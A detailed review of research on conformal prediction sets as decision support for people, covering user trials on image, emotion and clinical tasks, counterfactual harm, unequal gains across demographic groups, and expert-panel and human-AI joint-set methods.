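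Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added by software, a kind of image the classifier had not been trained on. The researchers balanced the photographs by difficulty and set size. They counted a photograph as hard if the classifier's score for the true label was below about 0.49.

On the easy distorted photographs, the classifier's top label was always right, and people were more accurate with shorter advice. They got 89.6% right with the top label, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the conformal set. The result was different for the hard distorted photographs, where it also depended on the size of the set.

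| Hard distorted photographs | No advice | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average): advice contains the true label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Smaller sets: people's accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average): advice contains the true label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Larger sets: people's accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

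People were almost twice as accurate with the smaller sets as they were without advice. The larger sets did not improve accuracy, but the other two displays reduced it. The top label was nearly always wrong on these photographs, and seeing it made people less accurate than having no advice.

Set size also mattered on undistorted photographs. On the hard ones, people shown conformal sets got 74.2% right when the sets averaged eight labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. On the photographs with the smaller sets, people shown the top ten labels got 64.5% right and people shown the top label got 55.6%, though the uncertainty ranges for the top ten and the conformal sets overlap.

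The advantage on distorted photographs depends on the sets still containing the true label, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee for images unlike the calibration cases. In this trial the sets grew long enough to keep coverage at 95% on the distorted photographs people saw. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, reports in the blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that coverage stayed above 80% over the whole collection of distorted images. She doubts a designer would know beforehand that coverage would stay so high.

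### Why the results differ

The trials disagree partly because they compared the conformal set with different displays. Cresswell and colleagues held coverage equal, so their result concerns the length of the list and how it varies. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the conformal set contained the true label far more often than the top ten did on hard distorted photographs, so some of its advantage there must come from including the right answer. On the easy photographs, every display included the right answer, so the set's extra labels could only distract.

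The sets averaged 2.5 labels or fewer in the main trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but about 34 across the photographs that people saw in the ImageNet trial. Half of those photographs were chosen because their sets were relatively large. People paid to label photographs may not have enough incentive to look through 34 labels for the right one.

Scores may also matter. In the trial with equal coverage, a top-three list looked the same whether the classifier's confidence was high or low, so only people with conformal sets had any indication of it. In the ImageNet trial, the fixed displays included scores, so a person could see whether the top label had 0.95 or 0.30, while people with conformal sets had only the number of labels to go by. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people with the top ten on easy distorted photographs. Of the 35 people in the top-ten group who said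 they trusted the predictions, about half said they relied on labels with high scores. None of the three trials showed people the same sets with and without scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Whether the team beat the classifier too

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people with conformal sets were more accurate on the object task than both the classifier and people without help. But every group beat the classifier's 83.3% on this task, including the group without help. On the other two tasks, the classifier was more accurate than every group. Its top label was right for 67.2% of the emotions, eight points more than people achieved with the sets. They couldn't have matched the classifier by copying its top label, because the display didn't mark which label that was in sets of more than one.

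Overall, participants in this trial chose a label outside the conformal set about as often as they should have. They chose a label from the set in 95% of object cases, 92% of emotion cases and 99% of name cases, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. They could have matched these rates without judging well which sets to reject, because they knew the coverage. For example, someone who rejected 8% of the emotion sets at random would match the stated rate but rarely reject a set that lacked the correct label.

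In the ImageNet trial, people were right 41% of the time without advice, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The classifier's top label was right for 57.5% of the photographs they saw, so with all three kinds of advice people were on average more accurate than either they or the classifier were alone. This was much easier to achieve because half of the photographs were selected as hard, judged by the classifier's own scores. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is 82.5%. On the easy photographs, where the top label was always right, people tended to score below the classifier. People corrected many of the classifier's errors in this trial, but in ordinary use they would have fewer errors to correct and more right labels to change to wrong ones.

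The trial by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had no unaided group. People shown sets and people shown single labels both got 76% right, while the classifier's top label was right for 67% of the photographs chosen for the trial. In a separate check, 20 people without help got 69% right on other, randomly chosen CIFAR-100 photographs. This is weak evidence that either kind of advice makes people more accurate than they or the classifier would be alone, because the groups were very small and the unaided people saw different photographs.

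### Speed and trust

A shorter list of options doesn't reliably save time. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets made people significantly faster only on the name task. On the emotion task, people without help had the shortest average time, though the difference could be due to chance. Reading a set takes time, which can cancel the time saved by considering fewer labels. Participants in the ImageNet trial took about 20 minutes for their 16 photographs, and slightly longer with the top ten labels or a conformal set than with one label or none.

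People's opinions of the advice are a poor guide to how much it helps. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller's participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10, averaging 8.0 with sets and 5.9 with single labels. They also rated the sets as more useful, yet the two groups were equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked people what they would pay, out of possible earnings of $8, to have the same advice in another round. The averages were $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for conformal sets, all roughly twice what the advice had added to people's earnings. People offered the most for the top ten, although conformal sets had added the most to earnings.

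### Trained specialists

The participants in these trials were crowd workers. Specialists may use a shortlist differently, because they know more about the task and may be more confident in their own judgement. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 clinicians from nine American medical institutions, who each spent about eight hours annotating doctors' notes. For every phrase they marked, such as "carbo" for the drug carboplatin, the system suggested ten entries from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 medical concepts. The clinicians could choose one of these or search for another, and the researchers varied how good the suggestions were.

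The clinicians usually noticed when none of the ten entries was right, and searched for the right one. They did worse when the right entry was missing from a list where they would have expected it, and tended to accept a poorer match. This suggests that specialists using prediction sets are least likely to catch a missing label in a case that looks routine.

Levy and colleagues also tested a stronger form of help, in which the system marked and labelled phrases in advance. The clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more hesitant to fix badly chosen phrases and took less initiative in adding their own, though they described themselves as thorough in the exit survey. A clinician's earlier performance on the task did not predict how much they trusted the system when it was wrong.

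Google's *Interpreting skin conditions with AI* describes a tool that uses photographs and a patient's medical history to list matching skin conditions. In 2021, Jain and colleagues studied the tool with 40 clinicians who were not skin specialists, such as primary care physicians and nurse practitioners. The clinicians had to name the condition and recommend a next step, such as a biopsy or a referral, so the list had to help with more than finding the right label.

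*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a study with 37 health professionals and 128 skin conditions. Twenty of the professionals were dermatologists or dermatology trainees, and the rest worked in general practice or other roles. Each wrote down a diagnosis and up to two alternatives before seeing the top three from PanDerm, the paper's model. This order lets researchers compare the same person's answers with and without the advice, which the crowd trials could not do. But someone who has already committed to a diagnosis may read the list differently from someone who sees it first.

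Specialists also may not agree on one true label. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, experts labeled small sections of cervical images, sometimes giving a section more than one label. Conformal sets matched the experts' own sets exactly in only about a third of cases. Nobody used these sets to make a diagnosis, but the mismatch still matters. A set counts toward coverage if it contains the label recorded as true, while a pathologist who considers two categories plausible might want a set with exactly those two.

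A 2026 trial published in JAMA Dermatology tested lay people instead of clinicians. Lutton (2026) reports that they correctly identified 22.8% of skin conditions with an AI's predictions, compared with 7.9% in the control group. A third group, helped by panels of dermatologists secretly acting as the AI, identified 36.2%. The AI did not improve people's understanding of what to do next.

### What a coverage guarantee tells a decision maker

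Hullman and colleagues accept that a set may show more clearly than a single label that several answers fit the evidence, but they object that nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a conformal set. Suppose a doctor examines a patch of skin and the system gives the set {eczema, melanoma}. Whether to prescribe a cream or take a biopsy depends on how probable melanoma is and how bad each mistake would be. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could weigh the chance of each mistake against its harm. The set alone would look the same whether the probability of melanoma was 2% or 50%.

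The coverage rate doesn't fill this gap. People in the emotion task read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels in the set, but 92% is an average over many comments and may not hold for the one they are judging.

An expert who has examined the patient may also have information the classifier lacks, and would want to combine it with the classifier's evidence. They could use that information to revise a probability, but a set shows only that each label in it passed a threshold. Hullman and colleagues ask how designers should build sets for people who are expected to use their own knowledge.

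*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the average guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few calibration cases, because it holds for any number of them. According to the paper, the method is still valuable when the calibration set is large and the designer uses guarantees that apply to that particular set.

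Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) defended prediction sets in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, a month before the critique by Hullman and colleagues appeared. They prove that sets are the best way to express uncertainty for people who want to maximise their value at risk, which is the level of benefit they can count on in all but a share α of cases. The best rule for these people is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad, assuming that the true label is in the set.

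Invented numbers for the skin example show how the rule works:

| Action | Benefit if eczema | Benefit if melanoma | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a cream | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Take a biopsy | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The rule picks the biopsy, but would pick the cream if the set were {eczema}. The set is therefore enough for a very cautious doctor, but a doctor who wanted the highest average benefit would need the probability of melanoma, and would prescribe the cream whenever that probability was below about 3.6%.

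This answers part of the critique, for decisions in which some errors are far worse than others and a safe action exists. It doesn't help with the labelling tasks in these trials, where a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the set is {cat, dog}, either answer could be worth 0, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one, and the person must rely on what they see in the picture. The rule that Kiyani and colleagues describe also goes straight from the set to an action, so it gives no method for using an expert's private knowledge.

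### When to withhold the set

If advice helps in some cases and hurts in others, a designer could show it only where it helps. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for hard, unfamiliar images whose sets are very large, since people did as well without them. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had already built a similar system because standard sets were often too long. With the APS rule, a typical CIFAR-100 classifier gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images.

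Their method trains the classifier with one extra output, which means "leave this one to the expert". The designer computes the conformal threshold from only the calibration cases that the classifier doesn't hand over. In the earlier example, 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1 gave a threshold of 0.85. If the classifier hands over 20 of those cases, most of them with high nonconformity scores, the threshold becomes the 72nd smallest of the remaining 79 scores, which might be 0.70. A label then needs a score of 0.30 from the classifier to enter a set, instead of 0.15, so the sets get shorter. Coverage is still at least 90%, but only for the cases that come with a set.

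When the classifier handed over 20% of the cases, the average RAPS set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36 on CIFAR-100 and from 1.91 to 1.49 on CIFAR-10H. The paper offers a proof that sets shrink whenever the remaining cases are easier for the classifier on average. The proof assumes that a better average score implies a better threshold, which isn't true for every distribution of scores, but the sets did shrink at every handover rate the researchers tried. Handing over 20% of the cases also requires 25% more calibration cases to keep coverage equally stable.

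Babbar, Bhatt and Weller then compared this method with ordinary RAPS sets in two groups of 30 people, who labelled 15 CIFAR-100 photographs. People using the new method got 76% right, compared with 67% for those using ordinary sets (p = 0.002), and they rated the model as more trustworthy. For 12 of the photographs, both groups saw a set that contained the true label. On these, people with the new method's shorter sets got 88% right, compared with 81% for the other group, a difference that just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

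The new method left the other three photographs to the person, and the ordinary set for each lacked the true label. On these three, people with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set in 93% of their answers, while people without a set got roughly a quarter to a third right. The researchers had picked the 15 photographs to bring out the method's strengths, and Cresswell and colleagues object that such hand-picking breaks the coverage guarantee. The trial shows that withholding a misleading set can help, but not how much the method would help on photographs that nobody had selected.

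*Should I stay or should I show?* starts from the quantity that matters for this choice, the change in people's errors when they see the advice. For a case x, the value of showing it is

V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the probability that a person errs without the advice and r₁ the probability that they err with it. If people mislabel 40% of images like x alone and 15% with a set, the value is 0.25. When the system may show advice in at most a share B of cases, the best policy is to show it where V is largest, and never where V is negative, even if that leaves part of the budget unused.

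Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person and one case, so the researchers estimate r₀ and r₁ from the answers of different people. They do this class by class:

r(x) = sum, over every label y, of P(y is true, given x) × P(the person errs, given x and y)

They make this calculation once for people with advice and once for people without. The calculation helps because a set may prevent confusion about cats while adding to confusion about dogs, and a single estimate of the error rate would combine the two effects.

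Poor estimates can make the policy worse than never showing advice. The added error rate is at most √b × ε − λ × b, where b is the share of cases that get advice, ε is the typical (root mean square) error in the estimated values, and λ is the smallest estimated value for which the system shows advice. With b = 0.3, ε = 0.10 and λ = 0.05, people could be at most four percentage points less accurate than without advice.

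The researchers first replayed recorded answers. On the ImageNet-16H test images, the learned policy needed to show sets for at most 70% of the images to exceed the 85% accuracy that people reached when they always saw one. Accuracy peaked at about 86% when the policy could show sets for up to 90% of the images. That one-point gain amounts to two or three answers on the 240 images. The reported uncertainty comes from retraining the policy five times on the same data, so it doesn't include chance variation in people's answers. The clearer benefit on this task is that people needed fewer sets to reach the same accuracy. The answers with and without sets came from two separate experiments, so any difference in ability between the two groups of participants would distort the estimated values.

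Selective advice mattered more for spotting fraudulent emails. Always showing the classifier's label lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while the learned policy, limited to showing advice on 30% of cases, raised it from 79% to about 81%. A simpler policy, which showed advice on the cases where a classifier was least certain, never did better than showing none, so advice does not necessarily help in hard cases.

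The two user studies, with 545 people, tested the policy live. On the images, people were somewhat more accurate if the algorithm decided when to show a set than if they decided for themselves. The number of sets made a larger difference. People with a budget of 14 sets for 20 images got 83% right, and those with a budget of six got 74%. The classifier alone is right on about 85% of the full image collection, so these teams probably did not beat it.

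On the emails, people were less willing to follow advice they had not asked for. They got 82% right when the algorithm chose when to show them the classifier's label, and 83% when they chose for themselves. If the classifier's label had replaced the person's answer every time the algorithm showed it, accuracy would have been 85%, significantly higher than 82%.

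## Experts made wrong by the system, and groups who gain less

In the 1,000-image example, a strict system raised the expert's correct answers from 800 to 920. It also forced the expert to mislabel 18 images that they would have labelled correctly alone, because the sets for those images lacked the true label. If the images showed skin lesions, 18 patients would get a wrong diagnosis from a doctor who would have been right without the system.

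### Counterfactual harm

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez study such cases in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They define harm for a single case as

harm = max(0, R₀ − R₁)

where R₀ is 1 if the expert is right alone and 0 if not, and R₁ is the same for the answer that this expert would have given with the set. Harm is zero whenever the expert is wrong alone, because the answer can't get worse. The system's counterfactual harm is the average over all cases.

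The definition adapts one from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which compares the result of an action with what would have happened under a default action. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but the first harms nobody, while the second kills some who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients.

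Applied to prediction sets, the definition of harm by Richens and colleagues compares the answer an expert gave using the system with the one they would have given alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez instead start with the expert's unaided answer and consider how the system would have changed it. Averaged over the same experts and cases, both definitions measure how often someone is right alone but wrong with the system. The first definition requires data from a system already in use, which may harm people before anyone has measured the harm. The second can use labels that people gave without any system.

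### Estimating harm from unaided answers

Any estimate from unaided labels needs an assumption about how the same person would have answered with the set. The example's images fall into four groups:

| | Expert alone is right | Expert alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true label | 782 | 188 |
| Set lacks the true label | 18 | 12 |

Counterfactual monotonicity assumes that an expert who finds the true label in the full list would also find it in any shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the expert would be right alone but the set omits the true label. This happens in 18 of 1,000 cases, or 1.8%, and the other 782 cases that the expert gets right alone are unharmed. A designer can calculate the rate of harm from the true labels, the expert's unaided answers and the classifier's scores.

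No experiment can confirm this assumption, so the researchers advise caution about using the estimate in high-stakes work. The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, allows a shorter list to mislead some experts as long as average accuracy doesn't fall. Under that assumption, the 1.8% is a lower bound.

The upper bound adds 188 errors on covered images, because the expert alone gets 188 of these images wrong and makes no more errors on them with the system. In the worst case, the system corrects all the original errors, but the expert makes 188 new ones on images they would have got right alone. Harm could therefore be as high as 206 in 1,000, or 20.6%.

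A hospital that wanted to keep harm below 5% could not tell from this range whether the system was acceptable. The range was just as unhelpful on real data. For ImageNet-16H at noise level 110, with the VGG-19 classifier, the upper bound was about 23% at every threshold, even when the system shows all 16 labels. In that case the expert in effect works alone, so the true harm is zero and the 23% is the expert's own error rate. Because the bound is the same for a harmless system and a harmful one, it can't justify using either.

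Measuring people's answers with the system narrows the range considerably. In the example, the expert with the sets makes 80 errors, 50 of them on covered images. Only a case that ends in an error can count as harm, so the total is at most 18 + 50 = 68 cases, or 6.8%, without assuming monotonicity. This approach loses the advantage of needing only unaided labels, but people could use archived cases with known diagnoses, so no patient would be affected.

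Whether 1.8% or 6.8% is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to cause an error than to leave one uncorrected. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain from an action equals its benefit minus its harm, and they propose giving harm extra weight. At 1.8%, the system in the example corrects 138 answers and spoils 18, so it is worth using unless causing one error is worse than leaving 7.7 uncorrected. At 6.8%, it spoils 68 answers and must correct 188 to reach the same accuracy, which lowers that threshold to 2.8. Someone who takes "first, do no harm" seriously might accept the first system and reject the second, although both raise the expert's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

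Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing options by this kind of harm can produce a circular ranking. In their invented example, a patient with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The strong drugs help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do the weak drugs compared with the strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on the weak drugs than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud would instead rank treatments by expected utility, which can't produce a circular ranking.

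The circle depends on outcomes that have several grades, from death to a full cure. If an answer is only right or wrong, benefit minus harm equals the difference in accuracy, so this comparison always ranks systems consistently. The objection would matter more if designers graded the errors, as they would in medicine, but still counted only whether each patient did better or worse. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by weighing the size of each loss.

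### Keeping harm below a limit

To control harm, the researchers use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of other kinds of loss besides missing the true label. In their system, a larger threshold λ adds labels to the sets. The designer chooses a limit on harm and finds the smallest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of calibration cases, each with a true label and an unaided answer, and k is the number of those cases where the expert was right alone but the set omits the true label. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most four. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99, k must be zero.

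The reasoning resembles the counting argument for coverage. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new case as harmed, whatever its true outcome. If this count is at most five out of 100 exchangeable cases, the chance that the new case is harmed is at most 5%.

Raising the threshold λ only adds labels, so every threshold above the smallest acceptable one also meets the limit. The designer can pick the most accurate threshold in that range without weakening the guarantee. This is an advantage over the coverage guarantee, which requires the designer to fix α before seeing the calibration cases.

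A coverage target also limits harm, because under the stronger assumption the system can harm only cases where the set omits the true label. But the target also counts omissions in cases the expert would have got wrong anyway. In the example, the sets omit the true label in 3% of cases and cause harm in 1.8%, so a designer who wanted at most 2% harm and aimed for 98% coverage would show larger sets than necessary.

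The method is harder to use under the weaker assumption. As the threshold λ grows, the first part of the upper bound shrinks and the second part grows. The researchers divide the limit between the two parts, which gives a smallest and a largest acceptable λ, but sometimes no λ lies between them. With VGG-19 at noise level 110, the upper bound is about 23% for every λ, so the method cannot meet a 5% limit.

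### The trade-off with accuracy

The researchers tested the method on two datasets, with limits of 1% and 5%. They used 10% of the images for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated each test on 50 random splits. All the harm figures below depend on the stronger assumption.

The first test used the unaided labels from ImageNet-16H and five classifiers, whose accuracy at noise level 110 ranged from 0.691 to 0.846. The researchers calculated harm from real unaided answers but used the choice model to simulate accuracy with the sets. Every system that left out any labels caused some harm. The thresholds with the highest simulated accuracy had harm rates close to 1%. For each classifier, the most accurate system's harm rate was above 1%, so a 1% limit would exclude that system but a 5% limit would not.

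Harm is much higher when the system shows only the top label. VGG-19's top label is wrong for 15.4% of the images. As sets shrink and lose true labels, the upper bound rises by the share of those cases that people got right alone and falls by the share they got wrong. The bound stayed at about 23%, so people must have been right on roughly half of the images they could no longer label correctly. Replacing people with the classifier would raise accuracy by 7.5 points, from the 0.771 they reach alone to 0.846, but it would also harm about 7.7% of cases, which the accuracy figures don't show.

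The second test used the 194,407 answers that people gave with VGG-19's sets, so it measured both accuracy and harm from real answers. It showed the same trade-off, and the method again kept harm within the limits.

The researchers found almost no trade-off between accuracy and harm on the two milder levels of noise, where the images are easier. The trade-off may therefore be small on easy tasks, but all these results come from one collection of photographs. With small calibration sets, the method also rejected many thresholds that would have met the limit.

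The researchers suggest that sets could cause less harm if their design accounted for how similar the expert's mistakes are to the classifier's. Leaving the correct label out of a set does no harm if the expert would have missed it anyway. They also warn that a limit on average harm may hide large differences between demographic groups.

### Groups that gain less from the sets

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, measured such differences in people's accuracy. In the earlier trial with 450 participants, the sets had not helped equally with every kind of case, and on some they had lowered accuracy. The new trial had 600 participants and three tasks. The groups were the people whom the participants had to classify, not the participants themselves:

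- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 occupations and four age groups (younger, middle, older and unknown);
- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with ten occupations, for women and men;
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with eight emotions, for female and male actors.

For each task, 50 people worked without help, and three other groups of 50 each saw a different kind of set, all aimed at 90% coverage. The first kind used one conformal threshold for everyone. The second used a separate threshold for each demographic group to equalize coverage, which many researchers had treated as the standard of fairness. The third, average-k sets, used a single cutoff on the classifier's scores, set to produce a chosen average length. Each participant answered 50 cases after 20 practice ones, and those shown a set could still choose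 a label outside it.

The researchers compared the odds of a right answer with and without the sets, adjusting for how hard each case was. If people alone are right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, an odds ratio of 1.37 would mean they are right about 80% of the time with the sets, and a ratio of 0.91 would mean about 73%. The last column of the table is the odds ratio of the group that gained most divided by that of the group that gained least, so 1 means equal gains. The gap columns show the largest difference between groups.

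| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of largest to smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Threshold per group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Threshold per group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
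| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Threshold per group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

On every task, separate thresholds made the gains more unequal than a single threshold did. With photographs of younger people, whom the classifier recognized best, the odds ratio was 1.34 with one threshold and 1.37 with separate ones. For older people it fell from 1.08 to 0.91, and for people of unknown age from 1.06 to 0.91. With separate thresholds, participants therefore did slightly worse on these two groups than without help, though neither drop was statistically significant. With voices, the gains were almost equal under a single threshold. Equalizing coverage with separate thresholds raised the odds ratio from 1.34 to 1.43 for female actors and lowered it from 1.36 to 1.12 for male actors.

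Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. A classifier that does worse on one group usually covers that group less often. To equalize coverage, the designer has to add labels to that group's sets, while the easier group's sets get shorter. People choose more accurately from short sets, especially those with a single label, so the easier group gains even more. In the photograph task, equalizing coverage cut the coverage gap from 11.4 points to 2.6 but quadrupled the gap in set size.

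They therefore recommend giving all groups sets of the same average size, or single-label sets equally often. Across the trial, differences in gain followed differences in set size much more closely than differences in coverage. But the average-k sets for biographies were almost identical in size for women and men, and the gains were still as unequal as with separate thresholds. Equal set size therefore seems to help, but not enough to make the gains equal. The trial also tested only existing kinds of sets, not ones the researchers had built to be equal in size.

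### Newer results and the strict system

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, tested more methods by replacing the participants with language models. Cresswell is one of the researchers, so this isn't an independent check. They first repeated the three tasks with the models. Separate thresholds raised the ratio of gains from 1.09 to 1.38 for photographs (1.26 to 1.51 with people), from 1.11 to 1.79 for voices (1.01 to 1.28 with people), and only from 1.07 to 1.08 for biographies (1.12 to 1.33 with people). The models reproduced the direction of the effect each time but not its size, so they are better suited to ranking methods than to predicting how unequal people's gains will be.

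They then compared five methods on these tasks and a fourth, predicting income brackets for different racial groups. In all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in set size between groups tended to give more equal gains, and methods with smaller gaps in coverage tended to give less equal ones, though each trend is based on only five methods.

Liu and colleagues recommend label-clustered sets, which group labels of similar difficulty and give each cluster its own threshold. A label such as "nurse" then has the same threshold whether the biography describes a woman or a man. Another method, which limits set size first and lets coverage vary, gave the most equal gains for photographs and biographies. But its sets helped the models less and were longer, averaging 3.50 labels for photographs, compared with 2.62 for a single threshold.

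Other researchers still define fairness by coverage. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) adapts standard fairness measures to check whether a label is in the set instead of whether the classifier predicted it, and limits the largest coverage gap between groups. Set sizes may also be possible to equalize only up to a point. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) treats set size as a measure of the ambiguity left in a case and uses information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. If one group's cases are more ambiguous, shortening that group's sets leaves out more true labels.

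How much that matters depends on whether people may answer outside the set, as they could in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues. A strict system, which doesn't allow this, would force wrong answers on one age group 11.4 percentage points more often than on another if it used the single threshold for photographs. The fairness case for equal coverage is much stronger in such a system, and the researchers' advice to equalize set size instead may not apply.

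For a strict system, a designer can estimate counterfactual harm for each group by counting the cases that people got right alone but whose correct label is missing from the set. This would show whether one group bears most of the forced errors even when average harm is low. Guaranteeing a limit on harm for every group takes more data, since a 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration cases from each group.

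## Several experts, joint sets and sequences of decisions

In the systems described so far, one person sees a set of labels and answers with one label. Researchers have also tried the idea with panels of experts, with sets that a person starts and an AI completes, and with a series of decisions in a game.

### Several experts choosing from one set

Paat and Shen simulate a panel of experts who all label the same image. Each expert first picks a label from the full list. The system then builds a conformal set and selects some of the experts, who must choose again from that set. The majority vote among these second answers becomes the final label.

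To select the experts, the system uses their confusion matrices to work out how strongly each first answer points to each label in the set. Suppose the set is {cat, dog} and one expert's answer of "cat" makes cat nine times as likely as dog. The answer then gives cat odds of 9 and dog odds of 1/9. The selection has four steps:

1. Drop every expert whose first answer is outside the set.
2. For each label in the set, multiply the odds that the remaining answers give it, leaving out odds of 1 or less.
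3. Treat the label with the highest product as if it were the true one.
4. Keep only the experts whose answers give this label odds above 1.

Here is an invented panel of five:

| Expert | First answer | Odds for cat | Odds for dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 9 | 1/9 |
| B | cat | 4 | 1/4 |
| C | dog | 1/7 | 7 |
| D | dog | 1/2 | 2 |
| E | deer | dropped | dropped |

A simple vote between cat and dog would be tied. The product is 36 for cat and 14 for dog, so the system asks A and B to choose again. Both have just said "cat" and will probably repeat it, so the selection largely settles the answer. The method also doesn't save the experts any work, because all five label every image before the selection.

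Paat and Shen prove a lower limit on the panel's accuracy:

accuracy ≥ (1 − α) × P(the product of all the experts' odds for the true label is above 1)

This limit applies if the system combines the answers by multiplying their weights, but the simulations use a majority vote. Paat and Shen then ask when choosing from a set is better than choosing from all the labels. They show that their limit is at least as high as an earlier one for unrestricted panels if α is 0 and the product of the odds with the set exceeds the product without it by more than 1.

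These conditions almost assume the conclusion. Odds are never negative, so if one product exceeds another by more than 1, it must itself be above 1, which already puts the new limit at 100%. Setting α to 0 also forces the conformal method to include every label. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the simulations.

For CIFAR-10H, Paat and Shen report these accuracies, averaged over ten random splits. One unaided expert scores 95.2%.

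| | DenseNet | PreResNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.3% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| One expert with conformal sets | 97.7% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| Several experts' unrestricted labels, merged with the classifier's scores | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Five experts, selected with the conformal set | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

The selected panel makes 15 to 19 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 23 to 34 for one expert using sets. But these single-expert results are worse than those in the original CIFAR-10H simulations, so the panel's advantage may be partly due to a weak baseline.

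Raising α lowers a good panel's accuracy, from 98.5% at α = 1% to 97.0% at 3%, 94.9% at 5% and 92.9% at 7%. From 3% upwards, accuracy is almost exactly 1 − α, so the panel must be right nearly every time the set contains the true label, and coverage limits its accuracy. At 5%, the panel does worse than one person working alone. Strong panels, like strong individual experts, therefore do best with high coverage.

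Paat and Shen tested on ImageNet-16H with the mildest distortion and sets that averaged about three labels. The selected panel was more accurate than randomly selected experts and than panels using top-k sets. It also did better than the whole panel choosing from the conformal sets, except with the smallest calibration set (180 images), where the difference was not significant (p = 0.93). These tests compare repeated splits of the same 1,200 images, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new images.

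All the simulated experts draw their labels from the same pool of recorded answers. Paat and Shen leave panels with unequal skills to later work, although choosing among experts should matter most for such panels. The method also multiplies odds as if the experts erred independently, so if four of the five had learned the same mistake in training, the system would count it four times. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also uses conformal prediction with several experts, but to decide when to hand cases over to them, without training a separate deferral rule.

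### Sets that a person starts and the AI finishes

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the usual order. The person first proposes a set of plausible labels, H. The AI then removes some of them, adds others and returns a joint set, J. The researchers look for the smallest sets, on average, that meet two requirements:

P(J omits the true label, given that H contained it) ≤ ε

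P(J contains the true label, given that H omitted it) ≥ 1 − δ

An AI that meets the ε requirement seldom drops a correct label the person had, and one that meets the δ requirement often recovers a correct label the person missed. The researchers use "counterfactual harm" for cases where the AI drops a correct label the person had. In strict systems, harm is measured instead by counting final answers that are wrong because of the system.

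If the AI knew the true probability of every label, the best joint sets would follow a simple rule with two thresholds. A label enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most b for labels the person proposed, or at most a for all others. In practice the classifier's scores stand in for the probabilities. Take the blurred cat again, with scores of 0.48 for dog, 0.44 for cat and 0.04 for deer, and suppose the person proposes {cat, deer}. With b = 0.95 and a = 0.55, the rule gives:

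| Label | Did the person propose it? | 1 − score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | 0.56 | 0.95 | kept |
| deer | yes | 0.96 | 0.95 | removed |
| dog | no | 0.52 | 0.55 | added |

The joint set is {cat, dog}. A conformal system working alone would apply one threshold to all labels, so the person's opinion could not affect the set.

To find the thresholds, the designer splits the calibration cases by whether the expert's set contained the true label. The usual conformal calculation gives b from the cases where it did and a from the cases where it didn't. Each requirement then holds for its own group, but there are few cases for setting a when the expert is good. If the expert's sets contain the true label in 96% of 1,000 calibration cases, only 40 are left for setting a.

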